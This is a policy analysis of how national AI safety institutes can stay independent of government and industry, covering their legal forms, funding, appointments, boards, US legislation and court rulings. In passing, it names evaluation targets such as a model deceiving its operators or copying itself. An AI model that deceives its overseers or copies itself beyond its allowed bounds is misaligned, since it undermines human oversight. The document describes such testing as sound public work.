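# How national AI safety institutes can involve academia, industry and civil society and stay independent of government

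## What national AI safety institutes are and what independence means

A national AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, researches the risks they pose and advises its government. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By 2026 nine countries and the European Union belonged to a network of such bodies, though several of the institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

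Of these bodies, only the EU's can order a company to do anything. They examine models that private companies own, and ministers or legislatures control their budgets, so their findings can be awkward for both companies and politicians. They get much of their knowledge from company engineers, university researchers and civil society, meaning organisations outside government and business such as charities, rights groups, unions and consumer bodies. Multi-stakeholder governance is an arrangement in which all these groups take part in a body's decisions or work. It is difficult to involve them without letting any of them, or a minister, dictate the results.

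### What the institutes do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's founding document, gave it three functions: testing AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and sharing information among government, companies, researchers and the public. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that they also help set standards, and that testing is central to the rest of their work.

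An evaluation is a systematic examination of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The department named four areas for the first round: capabilities that could help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical weapon; effects on society, such as biased outputs and manipulation; whether determined users could break the safeguards; and signs that humans might lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Evaluations do not give a pass or fail result, and the department said from the start that the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for a company's decision to release one.

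This gives ministers warning of what AI models can do. In September 2026 the UK's AI minister told Parliament that, in the institute's tests, the length of hacking and other cyber tasks that the leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The founders wanted roughly this kind of figure, from a body with no model to sell.

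Some institutes also research questions that testing raises but cannot settle. The UK institute has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Standards work is slower and more public. The American body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, which is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", or how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it. Not every institute does all of this. Araujo and colleagues report that Japan's institute announced it would do no research and development of its own and planned to bring in test methods from its partners.

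The department also wanted the institute to be a "trusted intermediary" that could carry information among rival developers and between them and government. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what developers tell each other, and in 2023 they had no clear channel for sharing information with government either. But companies tend to trust a body that keeps their information confidential, which makes it harder for that body to earn the public's trust by disclosing what it knows.

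### From a British taskforce to an international network

The department gave several reasons why government should test AI models itself instead of leaving the work to developers and the few private evaluators that existed at the time. The companies that built the most advanced systems ran most of the evaluations themselves, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests can also only be run by a state. For example, testers need knowledge that governments keep secret to judge whether a model would really help somebody build a weapon. The department said the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

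Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, pointed out that what an institute can learn from testing a model depends largely on the kind of access it has. An institute that can only send questions to a finished model learns less than one that can look inside the model or test it before the company has given it safety training.

The British government acted first, announcing a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million in April 2023. It renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute in November, the same month as a summit at Bletchley Park where the governments present signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. The United States also announced its institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave.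 The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes, and the resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. A Chinese AI Safety Network exists, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it in 2024.

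In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from their title and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. When the members met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had just finished their first joint guidance. It covers how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full ability and keep comparable records, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

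The names of national institutes have changed in the same direction. The British government renamed its institute in February 2025 and put more weight on security risks, as the trade association techUK recounts in *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The American body is on its third name, after a change of administration. Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024) reports an expectation that later institutes, particularly in developing countries, would care more about innovation, but a first-wave institute has since put the word "innovation" in its name.

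| Country or bloc | Present name | Earlier names | Host body | Legal powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Foundation Model Taskforce; Frontier AI Taskforce; AI Safety Institute | Cabinet Office | None |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | None |
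| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | – | Information-technology Promotion Agency | None |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | – | Federal government | None |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | AI Evaluation Center filled the role in 2024 | Two public laboratories, Inria and LNE, ran the 2024 centre | None |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | None |
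| European Union | European AI Office | – | European Commission | Yes: can demand information and impose sanctions |

UK AISI changed departments in July 2026, when ministers broke up the science department. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* lists it as the responsibility of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

The European AI Office represents the EU in the network and has a unit for AI safety, but its main job is to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, across the European market. In its 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the think tank CFG found that the office was the only member with regulatory powers and doubted that it could do both jobs well. More than 104 days after its launch, the office still had no head for its safety unit, whereas the British taskforce had published a progress report and hired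 well-known researchers within 81 days. This compares two new bodies in their first months, one of them inside a much larger bureaucracy, so it is weak evidence about regulators in general.

### Four groups with different things to offer

A government gives a safety institute authority, money and classified information. In return it wants early warning of dangers, and usually it also wants its own country's AI industry to do well. The second aim can become part of an institute's mandate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American body evaluates risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, but it is also industry's main point of contact in government. "Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI. The body is also tasked to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American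 technologies by foreign governments". An institute with that mandate may still measure honestly, but it has an interest in how well American models perform in its evaluations.

AI companies have the models and the people who know how they were built. Araujo and colleagues note that these companies want to keep their trade secrets and avoid facing different demands in every country. A good result from a government laboratory presumably doesn't hurt them with customers either. Industry also includes firms that sell testing, and a state institute that tests for free could compete with them. The British department promised to complement such firms.

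Academics bring methods and the habit of looking for flaws in one another's work through peer review. They lack access to the models and the computing power to study them, and they generally insist on the freedom to publish. In its 2023 paper the department conceded that AI development was "too often kept out of reach of academia and civil society" and said that the institute would help to bring both in.

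Civil society organisations know about harms where they happen and can speak for people who will never meet a developer. Their involvement matters for the science as well as for fairness. Araujo and colleagues cite three critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research charity, who argued that testing a model in isolation cannot show its effects where people use it, and that common methods pay too little attention to bias. If they are right, an institute that never hears from those affected will measure the wrong things, however careful it is. In *Safer together*, a 2024 article, members of The Future Society, another non-profit, called for civil society to have a place in the international network as a voice for accountability. Civil society organisations did attend the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, alongside industry leaders, but attending a meeting gives them much less influence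 than helping to decide what the institutes test.

### Independence from whom, and in what respect

An institute is independent of government if it can choose its methods, reach findings and publish them without the approval of a minister or president, and independent of industry if it can do so without the approval of the companies whose models it tests. Regulatory capture occurs when a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to examine. It is a danger even for an institute that regulates nothing, because others will act on its findings.

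Both kinds of independence are matters of degree. Each has legal, financial, personal and editorial parts, and a body may be strong in one and weak in another.

Legal independence depends on the rules that set up an institute and define its powers. An institute has a statutory footing if an act of the legislature establishes it and sets out its duties and powers. A minister alone cannot then abolish it. Its independence from industry depends partly on whether it has a right to see models or only voluntary access, which a company grants by agreement and can withdraw. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found UK AISI weak on this point. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's view of the risk differs from the state's. The European AI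 Office has legal powers over companies, but it is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so these powers do not make it independent of politicians.

Independence also depends on who sets an institute's budget, for how long, and who can cut it. The British government offered its institute steady funding to the end of the decade, on condition that the institute kept showing a need for it. Congress funded the American institute year by year. Independence from industry may be at risk if an institute relies on income or free services from a developer.

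Personal independence depends on who hires and fires the leaders, and what other posts they hold or hope for. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy. A double role like this gets the institute heard by the top of government, but it also makes one person answerable for both the tests and advice on the policy they inform. Experience in industry raises a similar worry, which is hard to avoid because the developers employ so many of the people who understand frontier models. CFG noted that Leung had come from OpenAI.

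Editorial independence depends on who decides what the institute tests, what goes in its reports and when they are published. Some results should stay secret, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon. The founding paper for UK AISI commits the institute to sharing findings "as appropriate", which is sensible but doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

A public body can have legal independence from government while its leaders' personal independence from industry is in doubt, as happened at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Parliament set up this research funder by statute in 2022 as an arm's-length body, which means that government pays for it but its own leadership runs it day to day under a founding document. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about ARIA's chair,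 Matt Clifford, who had taken what she described as a global lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to stay on at ARIA. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment had come before the decision, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the chair step aside from particular decisions.

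### Two pulls at once

An AI safety institute depends on the government and AI companies, but it should keep its distance from both. The government provides its budget and classified information and can attach conditions to them, which gives ministers influence over the institute. Companies provide the models, and where access is voluntary, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Even testers acting in good faith will be more careful about how they word a report if they want access to the company's next model.

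An institute also cannot simply distance itself from both government and industry. Araujo and colleagues suggest that an institute's place in government probably helped it get access to models, because companies that refuse a request may later be compelled to comply. If so, an institute that cut itself off from government would lose some of its bargaining power with companies as well as its budget.

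People disagree about whether safety institutes should have legal powers. Araujo and colleagues thought in 2024 that institutes could work with companies more easily if other agencies handled regulation, though they also saw a case for keeping expertise and enforcement in one body, which might make the rules technically sounder. CFG worried that an institute with regulatory powers would find it harder to win developers' trust. By November 2026, the MPs' committee had listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten critical gaps in British AI safety policy.

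Competence gives an institute some bargaining power of its own. A few AI companies told CFG's researchers that they chose to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, and the companies had a reason to be polite, but their account is plausible because a developer learns more from a good tester than from a bad one. However, good testers are expensive, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

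## Legal form and place in government

Governments have put their AI safety institutes in ministries, a measurement agency, state laboratories, a university and networks of existing bodies. This choice determines who can close the institute, whose priorities it follows and whether the security services will share secrets with it. An institute close to ministers can get money and classified information quickly but lose its mandate just as quickly. One further away is harder to interfere with but may struggle to get access to AI systems worth testing. The table starts with the form closest to ministers.

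| Form | Example | Who can close or rename it | Who sets its work | Secret information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a ministry or at the centre of government | UK AISI | Ministers | Ministers and the unit's leaders | Yes | Any reshuffle can move it or change its purpose |
| Unit in a standards agency | The US centre at NIST | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department | Yes, with security agencies | A new administration can rewrite its mandate |
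| Unit in a public agency or research institute | Japan, South Korea | Supervising ministry | Several ministries, or one ministry and the host | What ministries pass on | It has many masters, or a host with other interests |
| University centre | Singapore | Funding agency or university | Funding agency and researchers | Little | The host or funder loses interest |
| Network of existing bodies | France, China | Coordinating office, or members by leaving | Coordinating office and members | Some members hold it | It is nobody's main job |
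| Statutory arm's-length body | Office for Budget Responsibility (UK) | Legislature | The body, within its act | If the act or government allows | Government can go around it |
| Freestanding endowed institute | A 2026 American proposal | Its trustees | Its own researchers | Only with government clearance | It may have no access and no influence |

### Inside a ministry or a standards agency

British ministers set up UK AISI without an act of Parliament, so they can also move, rename or close it without one. According to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers informed both Houses about the renamed institute in a written statement on 24 February 2025. They did not need a vote, and the prime minister did not need one in July 2026 to break up the science department and move the institute to the Cabinet Office.

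The AI Security Institute is part of the Cabinet Office, although for some months official pages disagreed about this. In October 2026 the institute's website still described it as a directorate of the science department, which no longer existed. GOV.UK, the government's central website, listed the institute as part of the Cabinet Office in November, which agrees with the fact sheet that the UK government published when it announced the changes.

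According to the same fact sheet, the Cabinet Office took on responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use more AI. If UK AISI found a serious fault in a model that the civil service had just bought, the testers and the buyers would answer to the same ministers. This problem existed before, since the science department had also run digital government, but the prime minister's own office now has a more direct interest in AI doing well.

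Moving a unit also disrupts its work, even when nobody intends harm. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, pointed out that the science department had only just got through the upheaval of being set up when ministers broke it up. It expected the break-up to bring more uncertainty and a loss of focus. UK AISI did keep its minister, Kanishka Narayan, who also moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

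In return for this exposure, the institute gets access to people who would not normally work with outsiders. A letter from the science department, then known as DSIT, said UK AISI's scientists had worked with the defence ministry's laboratory to assess whether AI models had scientific abilities useful to the military. They also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cybersecurity. A charity or university centre could not easily arrange either collaboration.

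The American institute is one step further from politics because it sits within NIST, which has its own founding law, no regulatory powers and a long history of writing technical standards with companies. The institute has no founding law of its own. President Biden's Commerce Department created it, and President Trump's Commerce Secretary renamed it in June 2025. NIST's standing did not protect the institute's mandate, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department and the secretary can give its units new priorities.

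Scott Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, treated this as the strongest example of how fragile government institutes are. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he wrote that the US institute was "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years. He is right that the government changed the institute's purpose without asking Congress, and a later government could do the same. But "dismantled" goes too far, since the renamed body still tests models for cyber and weapons risks.

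### Hosted institutes and networks

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public corporation under the economy ministry that also works on cybersecurity. More than ten ministries and public bodies help steer the institute. This gives it contacts across government, but may make it hard to take on a subject that one of the ministries would rather avoid.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The laboratory also develops AI and transfers its technology to Korean firms, so the institute's testers work in the same organization as people who build and promote AI. South Korea has gone further than Japan in giving its institute a legal basis. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science minister clear authority to operate a safety institute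 but does not require the minister to keep one.

In May 2024 Singapore's government named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national AI safety institute, backed by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state agency. University researchers expect to choose their methods and publish their results, which helps with editorial independence but also makes a university an awkward place to keep information about weapons.

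A university can also close a centre for reasons of its own. Wallsten's example is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks, including those from AI. It had millions of pounds from donors and a higher public profile than the faculty that housed it. The faculty froze its fundraising in 2020 and declined to renew contracts in 2023, and the university closed it in April 2024. The institute blamed administrative friction, while some accounts also mention controversies about its director. A centre that a government has chosen as its national institute is probably safer, because the university would have to explain the closure to the government, but it still has to satisfy both.

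France created INESIA in January 2025 without setting up a new legal entity. It links four existing public bodies, including the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE and the national cybersecurity agency. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise jointly steer the work. This arrangement was quick to set up and brought in a member that already handles secrets. A hostile minister would also have little to abolish, since the members would keep their own staff and budgets. But each member has other work, which it will presumably protect first when money is short.

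The China AI Safety and Development Association has an even looser structure. It presented itself in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and it brings together universities, laboratories and state-linked think tanks. Some of its members develop large models themselves. The association is useful for dialogue because its members can speak to foreign institutes without committing the Chinese government to anything, but outsiders can't easily tell whose views they are hearing. India also relies on a network of partner institutions.

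### What a statute adds

An act of the legislature can give an institute protections and powers that a ministerial decision cannot. A government that wants to close the institute has to explain its reasons in public and then win a vote. If the act sets out the institute's duties, its head can cite them when a minister asks the institute to stop inconvenient work. The act can also give the institute powers over others, such as a right to see documents or AI models. In November 2024 the British science secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body by law, but two years later it had not done so.

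A statute can't guarantee funding, however. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise its members on science. In 1995 a new majority eliminated the office's funding and it closed within months, although the 1972 act is still in force. A legislature can also repeal a statute, and a British government with a comfortable majority can usually do this in a single session.

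The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is a good test of what a British statute can achieve. It writes the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. Chancellors used to control these forecasts and were often suspected of skewing them. George Osborne, then chancellor, set up an interim OBR inside the Treasury building in May 2010. Within weeks, it brought forward the release of some employment forecasts to the morning of prime minister's questions, where they helped the prime minister answer an attack, and critics questioned its independence. There may have been an innocent explanation, but this was hard to prove while the OBR borrowed its rooms and staff from the Treasury.

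A 2011 act of Parliament gave the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) a basis in law. The act gives the OBR complete discretion over how it does its work, as long as it is objective, transparent and impartial. The OBR has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and ministers cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a committee of MPs. But it must take the government's policies as they are and may not assess the effects of alternatives. This restriction has probably helped it survive, because ministers know that it won't publish a rival budget.

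In September 2022, Kwasi Kwarteng, then chancellor, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the OBR, although the office had offered to produce one. The 2011 act let the chancellor choose when to commission forecasts, so the OBR could write them independently but could not insist on producing one. Government bonds fell sharply after the announcement, and investors' complaints included the missing forecast. In 2024, Parliament passed an act that lets the OBR produce its own assessment if a government announces major tax or spending measures without asking for one.

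A law for UK AISI could copy much of this, including the discretion over methods and the limited remit. It would also have to address the problem Kwarteng exposed, because if ministers or companies could decide when the institute tests a model, they could avoid an unwelcome result by not asking for a test. But the OBR needs information from government departments, which Parliament can fairly easily order to cooperate. A safety institute needs models from private companies, most of them foreign in the British case, and a right to see those models would be much harder to write and enforce.

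### The Obernolte bill

In the United States, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would give the national institute a statutory basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill in the House on 18 June 2026 with support from both parties. The House science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted, would require the Commerce Secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The centre would measure risks to national and economic security, help government and outside bodies exchange information about them, and support American leadership in AI. It would evaluate American models and those of foreign adversaries. Companies could sign voluntary agreements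 for classified or unclassified evaluations, but the director would have no power to regulate. The committee also added work on standards for AI agents, on research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and on AI that does AI research.

Under the bill, a future Commerce Secretary could no longer simply close the centre or drop its security work, which would be a real improvement on the present position. The bill does much less to make the centre independent of the government of the day. The secretary, acting through the under secretary who oversees NIST, would appoint the director, and the bill sets no length of term and no grounds for dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to, and a director who can be dismissed at any time is less free to make that choice.

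One provision would let the director bypass the Commerce Department by sending assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. The director would also have a place in any White House process on AI policy. This would make it harder for the department to suppress a warning, but it wouldn't help if the White House itself wanted to ignore the warning.

The committee's version of the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) gives universities and nonprofits a somewhat stronger claim to be consulted than the original did. As introduced, the bill required the director to consult AI developers before publishing any standards, and did not name universities or charities. The committee removed the special place for developers, and its text says the director "shall seek to consult" private bodies, including small firms, academics and nonprofit organisations,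 as the director thinks appropriate. This is a weak duty, since a director could meet it with a few invitations. The text also defines nonprofits as organisations with charitable status under US tax law, which leaves out trade unions. The director could still consult unions, but would not have to try.

Companies get firmer promises than civil society does. The centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had provided, and no government body in the country could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These terms should make companies more willing to share information. They may also give a company a say in how much of an unflattering evaluation the public sees, depending on how much of the evaluation draws on the company's information.

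The section expires five years after enactment, so Congress would have to revisit the question. Until then the bill would authorise $20 million a year, which even Obernolte called insufficient. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The bill would also allow the Commerce Secretary to study whether to make the centre a separate agency of the department, though not an independent one.

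The bill is still a long way from becoming law. FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a science-policy news service's bill tracker, lists the committee vote of 25 June as the latest step. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, on a wider draft that would combine the centre's legal footing with limits on state AI laws. Roll Call described this draft as bipartisan too, but overriding state laws is much more contentious than running a testing centre. If the two go forward together, disagreement over state laws could long delay the centre's statute, even though nobody on the committee voted against the centre.

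### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, four days after the committee vote, the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to give such a centre stronger protection. For most of a century Congress had protected some agencies from presidents by giving them several members with fixed terms, whom a president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". The model was the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of these grounds. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), she was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

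The court ruled six to three that the dismissal was lawful, overturning *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protections against dismissal. *Supreme Court strengthens Trump's firing power at independent agencies* (Schonfeld, 2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, we overrule it." The ruling affects roughly two dozen agencies, but not the Federal Reserve, the central bank. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the ruling gave the president a power that neither Congress nor the Constitution had granted.

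The ruling does not change the existing centre at NIST, whose head never had this protection, but it affects what Congress could build next. Before the ruling, the obvious design for an independent American institute was a small commission with members from both parties, staggered terms and protection from dismissal. Congress can still create the commission and set the terms, but a president could now probably remove any member who published an unwelcome finding. Lawyers might argue that a body which only tests and publishes exercises no real executive power and so falls outside the ruling, but designing an institute around that argument would be risky.

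The US National Transportation Safety Board does for accidents roughly what a safety institute does for AI models. It investigates, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. Congress first put the board inside the new Department of Transportation in 1967, where it often had to examine mistakes by the department's own regulators. In 1974 Congress passed an act to separate the two, reasoning that a body which must criticise government agencies cannot do so properly while it belongs to one. By the same logic, an AI safety institute should not sit in a department that buys or promotes AI.

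The board also has a tested way of using industry's knowledge without letting industry decide the conclusion. After a plane crash, it invites the manufacturer, the airline and usually the unions to join the investigation as "parties". They supply engineers who know the aircraft and help establish the facts. They may submit their own views on the cause, but the board's staff do the analysis and its members vote on the conclusion. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. AI companies' engineers could similarly help a safety institute by explaining how a model works and checking facts, while the institute alone interprets the results.

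Five members run the board, no more than three from one party. The board's act limits their dismissal in the same way as the trade commission's act. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, before his term ended. Brown sued, relying on those limits. The Slaughter ruling has undermined most of his case. Schonfeld lists plane accidents among the matters that the affected agencies handle.

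This hasn't so far stopped the board from criticising government. In January 2026 it put much of the blame on the Federal Aviation Administration, the government's own air-safety regulator, for the previous year's collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people. That is encouraging, but it came before the ruling, and an administration can't easily keep such a collision quiet. It could much more easily suppress a worrying test result for an unreleased AI model. The board remains separate from the department, keeps its professional staff and still publishes its evidence, but its members now know that they can lose their jobs because of how they vote.

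Congress could put an institute in the legislative branch. That branch already includes the Government Accountability Office, an audit agency whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. An institute there would have no enforcement powers, but the present one has none either. Intelligence agencies might share less with it, and it would depend for funding on Congress, which defunded the Office of Technology Assessment.

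### A freestanding institute

Wallsten proposes a research institute entirely outside government, with fourteen resident scholars and a $250 million endowment that would support a budget of about $12 million a year. Two or three leading AI companies and one or two foundations would provide the founding money. The gift would be irrevocable, so that a company could not threaten to withdraw it after a critical report. Donors would have no board seats and no veto, trustees' terms would be staggered, and the rules on conflicts of interest would be public. He would also keep the institute away from Washington and Brussels, so that its staff wouldn't spend their time on political networking.

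Parts of this have precedents. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The Santa Fe Institute, a private research centre in New Mexico, has stayed independent for four decades while companies pay for access to its ideas without directing its research. Wallsten contrasts these with the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and still largely fund. He thinks its need for their goodwill puts it under pressure to seek consensus and avoid findings that would make them uncomfortable.

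An irrevocable endowment protects an institute well from donor pressure after the gift but, as Wallsten admits, less well from pressure at the start. He cites research finding that the founders of public agencies have the most influence when they set them up, through the choice of board and mandate. If the companies help pick the first trustees, and the trustees pick their successors, the companies' preferences could last for decades without further pressure. It is also unclear who would hold the institute to account. Wallsten notes that RAND, the research corporation he takes as his model, had great influence on American nuclear strategy without democratic oversight. He wants outside reviewers to judge whether his institute is useful, and wants it to be possible to close it if it isn't. But the trustees would presumably have to make that decision, and boards rarely vote to close their own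 organisations.

Wallsten's institute would also not replace a national safety institute. It would study how companies and states compete, whether AI companies' safety policies constrain them and which kinds of regulation work. It would leave model testing to company testers and safety institutes. This is partly deliberate, because an institute that needs no access to models doesn't have to stay on good terms with their owners. Not testing models is also why $12 million a year is enough. An endowment with the same rate of spending would need about $2.1 billion to support the $100 million a year that Obernolte wanted for the American centre.

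Secrecy, as well as money, is an obstacle to testing from outside government. The British science department argued for state testing on the grounds that only a government has the secret knowledge that some weapons tests need, and Obernolte's bill follows the same thinking in providing for classified evaluations. That is not strictly true, since RAND, a private body, does classified work, and contractors run the American nuclear weapons laboratories. But they depend on the government to clear their staff and pay for the work, and it can stop doing either. An endowed institute that wanted to run such tests would need the same permission, and would lose some of the independence that its endowment gave it.

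The argument also covers only some of the risks, because testers don't need secret information to find out whether a model manipulates people, treats some groups unfairly or deceives its operators. The harder problem in those tests is getting access to the model, and a freestanding institute would have to rely on companies' goodwill unless a law required them to provide it. A country might therefore do best to keep weapons tests in a state body and fund independent researchers outside it, who could check the state body's other work and say publicly when a government ignores the results.

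## Appointments, budgets and staff

A government can replace an institute's director, cut its budget or let its best people go without changing its founding law. Companies can exert weaker pressure of the same kind by offering to pay for the institute's work or by hiring its staff. Most of these steps need no new law, and outsiders may hear of them only when somebody resigns.

### The director

The US Commerce Department chooses the head of the American institute without a Senate vote, and the post has no fixed term or listed grounds for dismissal. In spring 2026 the department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was removed because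 the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to her sources, Burns was still being onboarded.

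It is reasonable to worry about a chief tester who has just left one of the companies being tested. A rule to address this would apply to every company, and candidates would know about it before they accepted the job. But if the Post's account is right, the objection to Burns came late and concerned one company that the White House was quarrelling with. An administration that doesn't have to give reasons can use a conflict of interest as a pretext in this way.

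Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST took over as acting director. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, served for a year. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in February 2025, soon after the change of president.

British ministers have similar freedom over the top posts at UK AISI. When the Cabinet Office announced Jade Leung's move to vice-chair in September 2026, it did not give the length of her term or describe a selection process. It also said she would become a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. A post at a university think tank is much less troubling than one at an AI developer, but the institute should still publish such interests and explain how it will handle them.

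A fixed term gives limited protection if the law does not restrict the grounds for dismissal. The head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official jobs figures, has a four-year term and needs the Senate's approval. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau published weak figures, and accused her without evidence of rigging them. She had more than two years left in her term, but nothing in the law limited the president's reasons for ending it.

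A stronger design would give the director a single non-renewable term, longer than an election cycle, to remove the incentive to please whoever decides on reappointment. It would also list the grounds for dismissal and require the minister to send written reasons to the legislature and get a committee's consent, as the Office for Budget Responsibility's act does for its chair. In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* has probably removed the legal force of listed grounds for a body in the executive branch. Congress could still require the government to publish its reasons, which would at least make a dismissal more embarrassing.

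The law should also set out what happens when the top post is vacant. At the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the deputy commissioner, a career statistician, took over and the bureau kept publishing by its usual methods. The American safety institute's acting head was already running all of NIST, an agency with a budget of more than a billion dollars. Acting heads are also easier to influence, because some of them want the permanent job. If the law named a career deputy as the automatic stand-in and set a deadline for the next appointment, governments would be less tempted to leave the post vacant.

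The wider bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are drafting, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), does little of this. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a director within three months of setting up the centre. The clause on the director sets no term and no grounds for dismissal. The secretary would have to consult the White House science office and the secretaries of energy, defence and homeland security when setting up the centre, but would not have to consult anyone outside the executive branch.

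### Boards that decide and boards that advise

A governing board makes decisions. It usually approves the budget and the programme of work, and may hire and dismiss the director. An advisory board gives opinions that the director or minister can ignore. The two are easy to confuse because both tend to have eminent members and appear on the institute's website.

UK AISI has had advisers from the start. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined the advisory board of the taskforce that preceded it, as CFG noted. The institute has a chair and a vice-chair, but it is part of a department, so ministers make the final decisions. In the United States, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology advises NIST as a whole, and by law most of its members come from American industry. The committee reviews NIST's budget and programmes but cannot change them.

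The closest thing to a governing board at the other institutes is a steering group of officials. Several ministries steer Japan's institute, for example, and two government offices steer France's. None of the national institutes seems to have a board on which outsiders could outvote the government. ARIA, the British research funder, has a governing board, but the minister appoints its chair and the other outside members.

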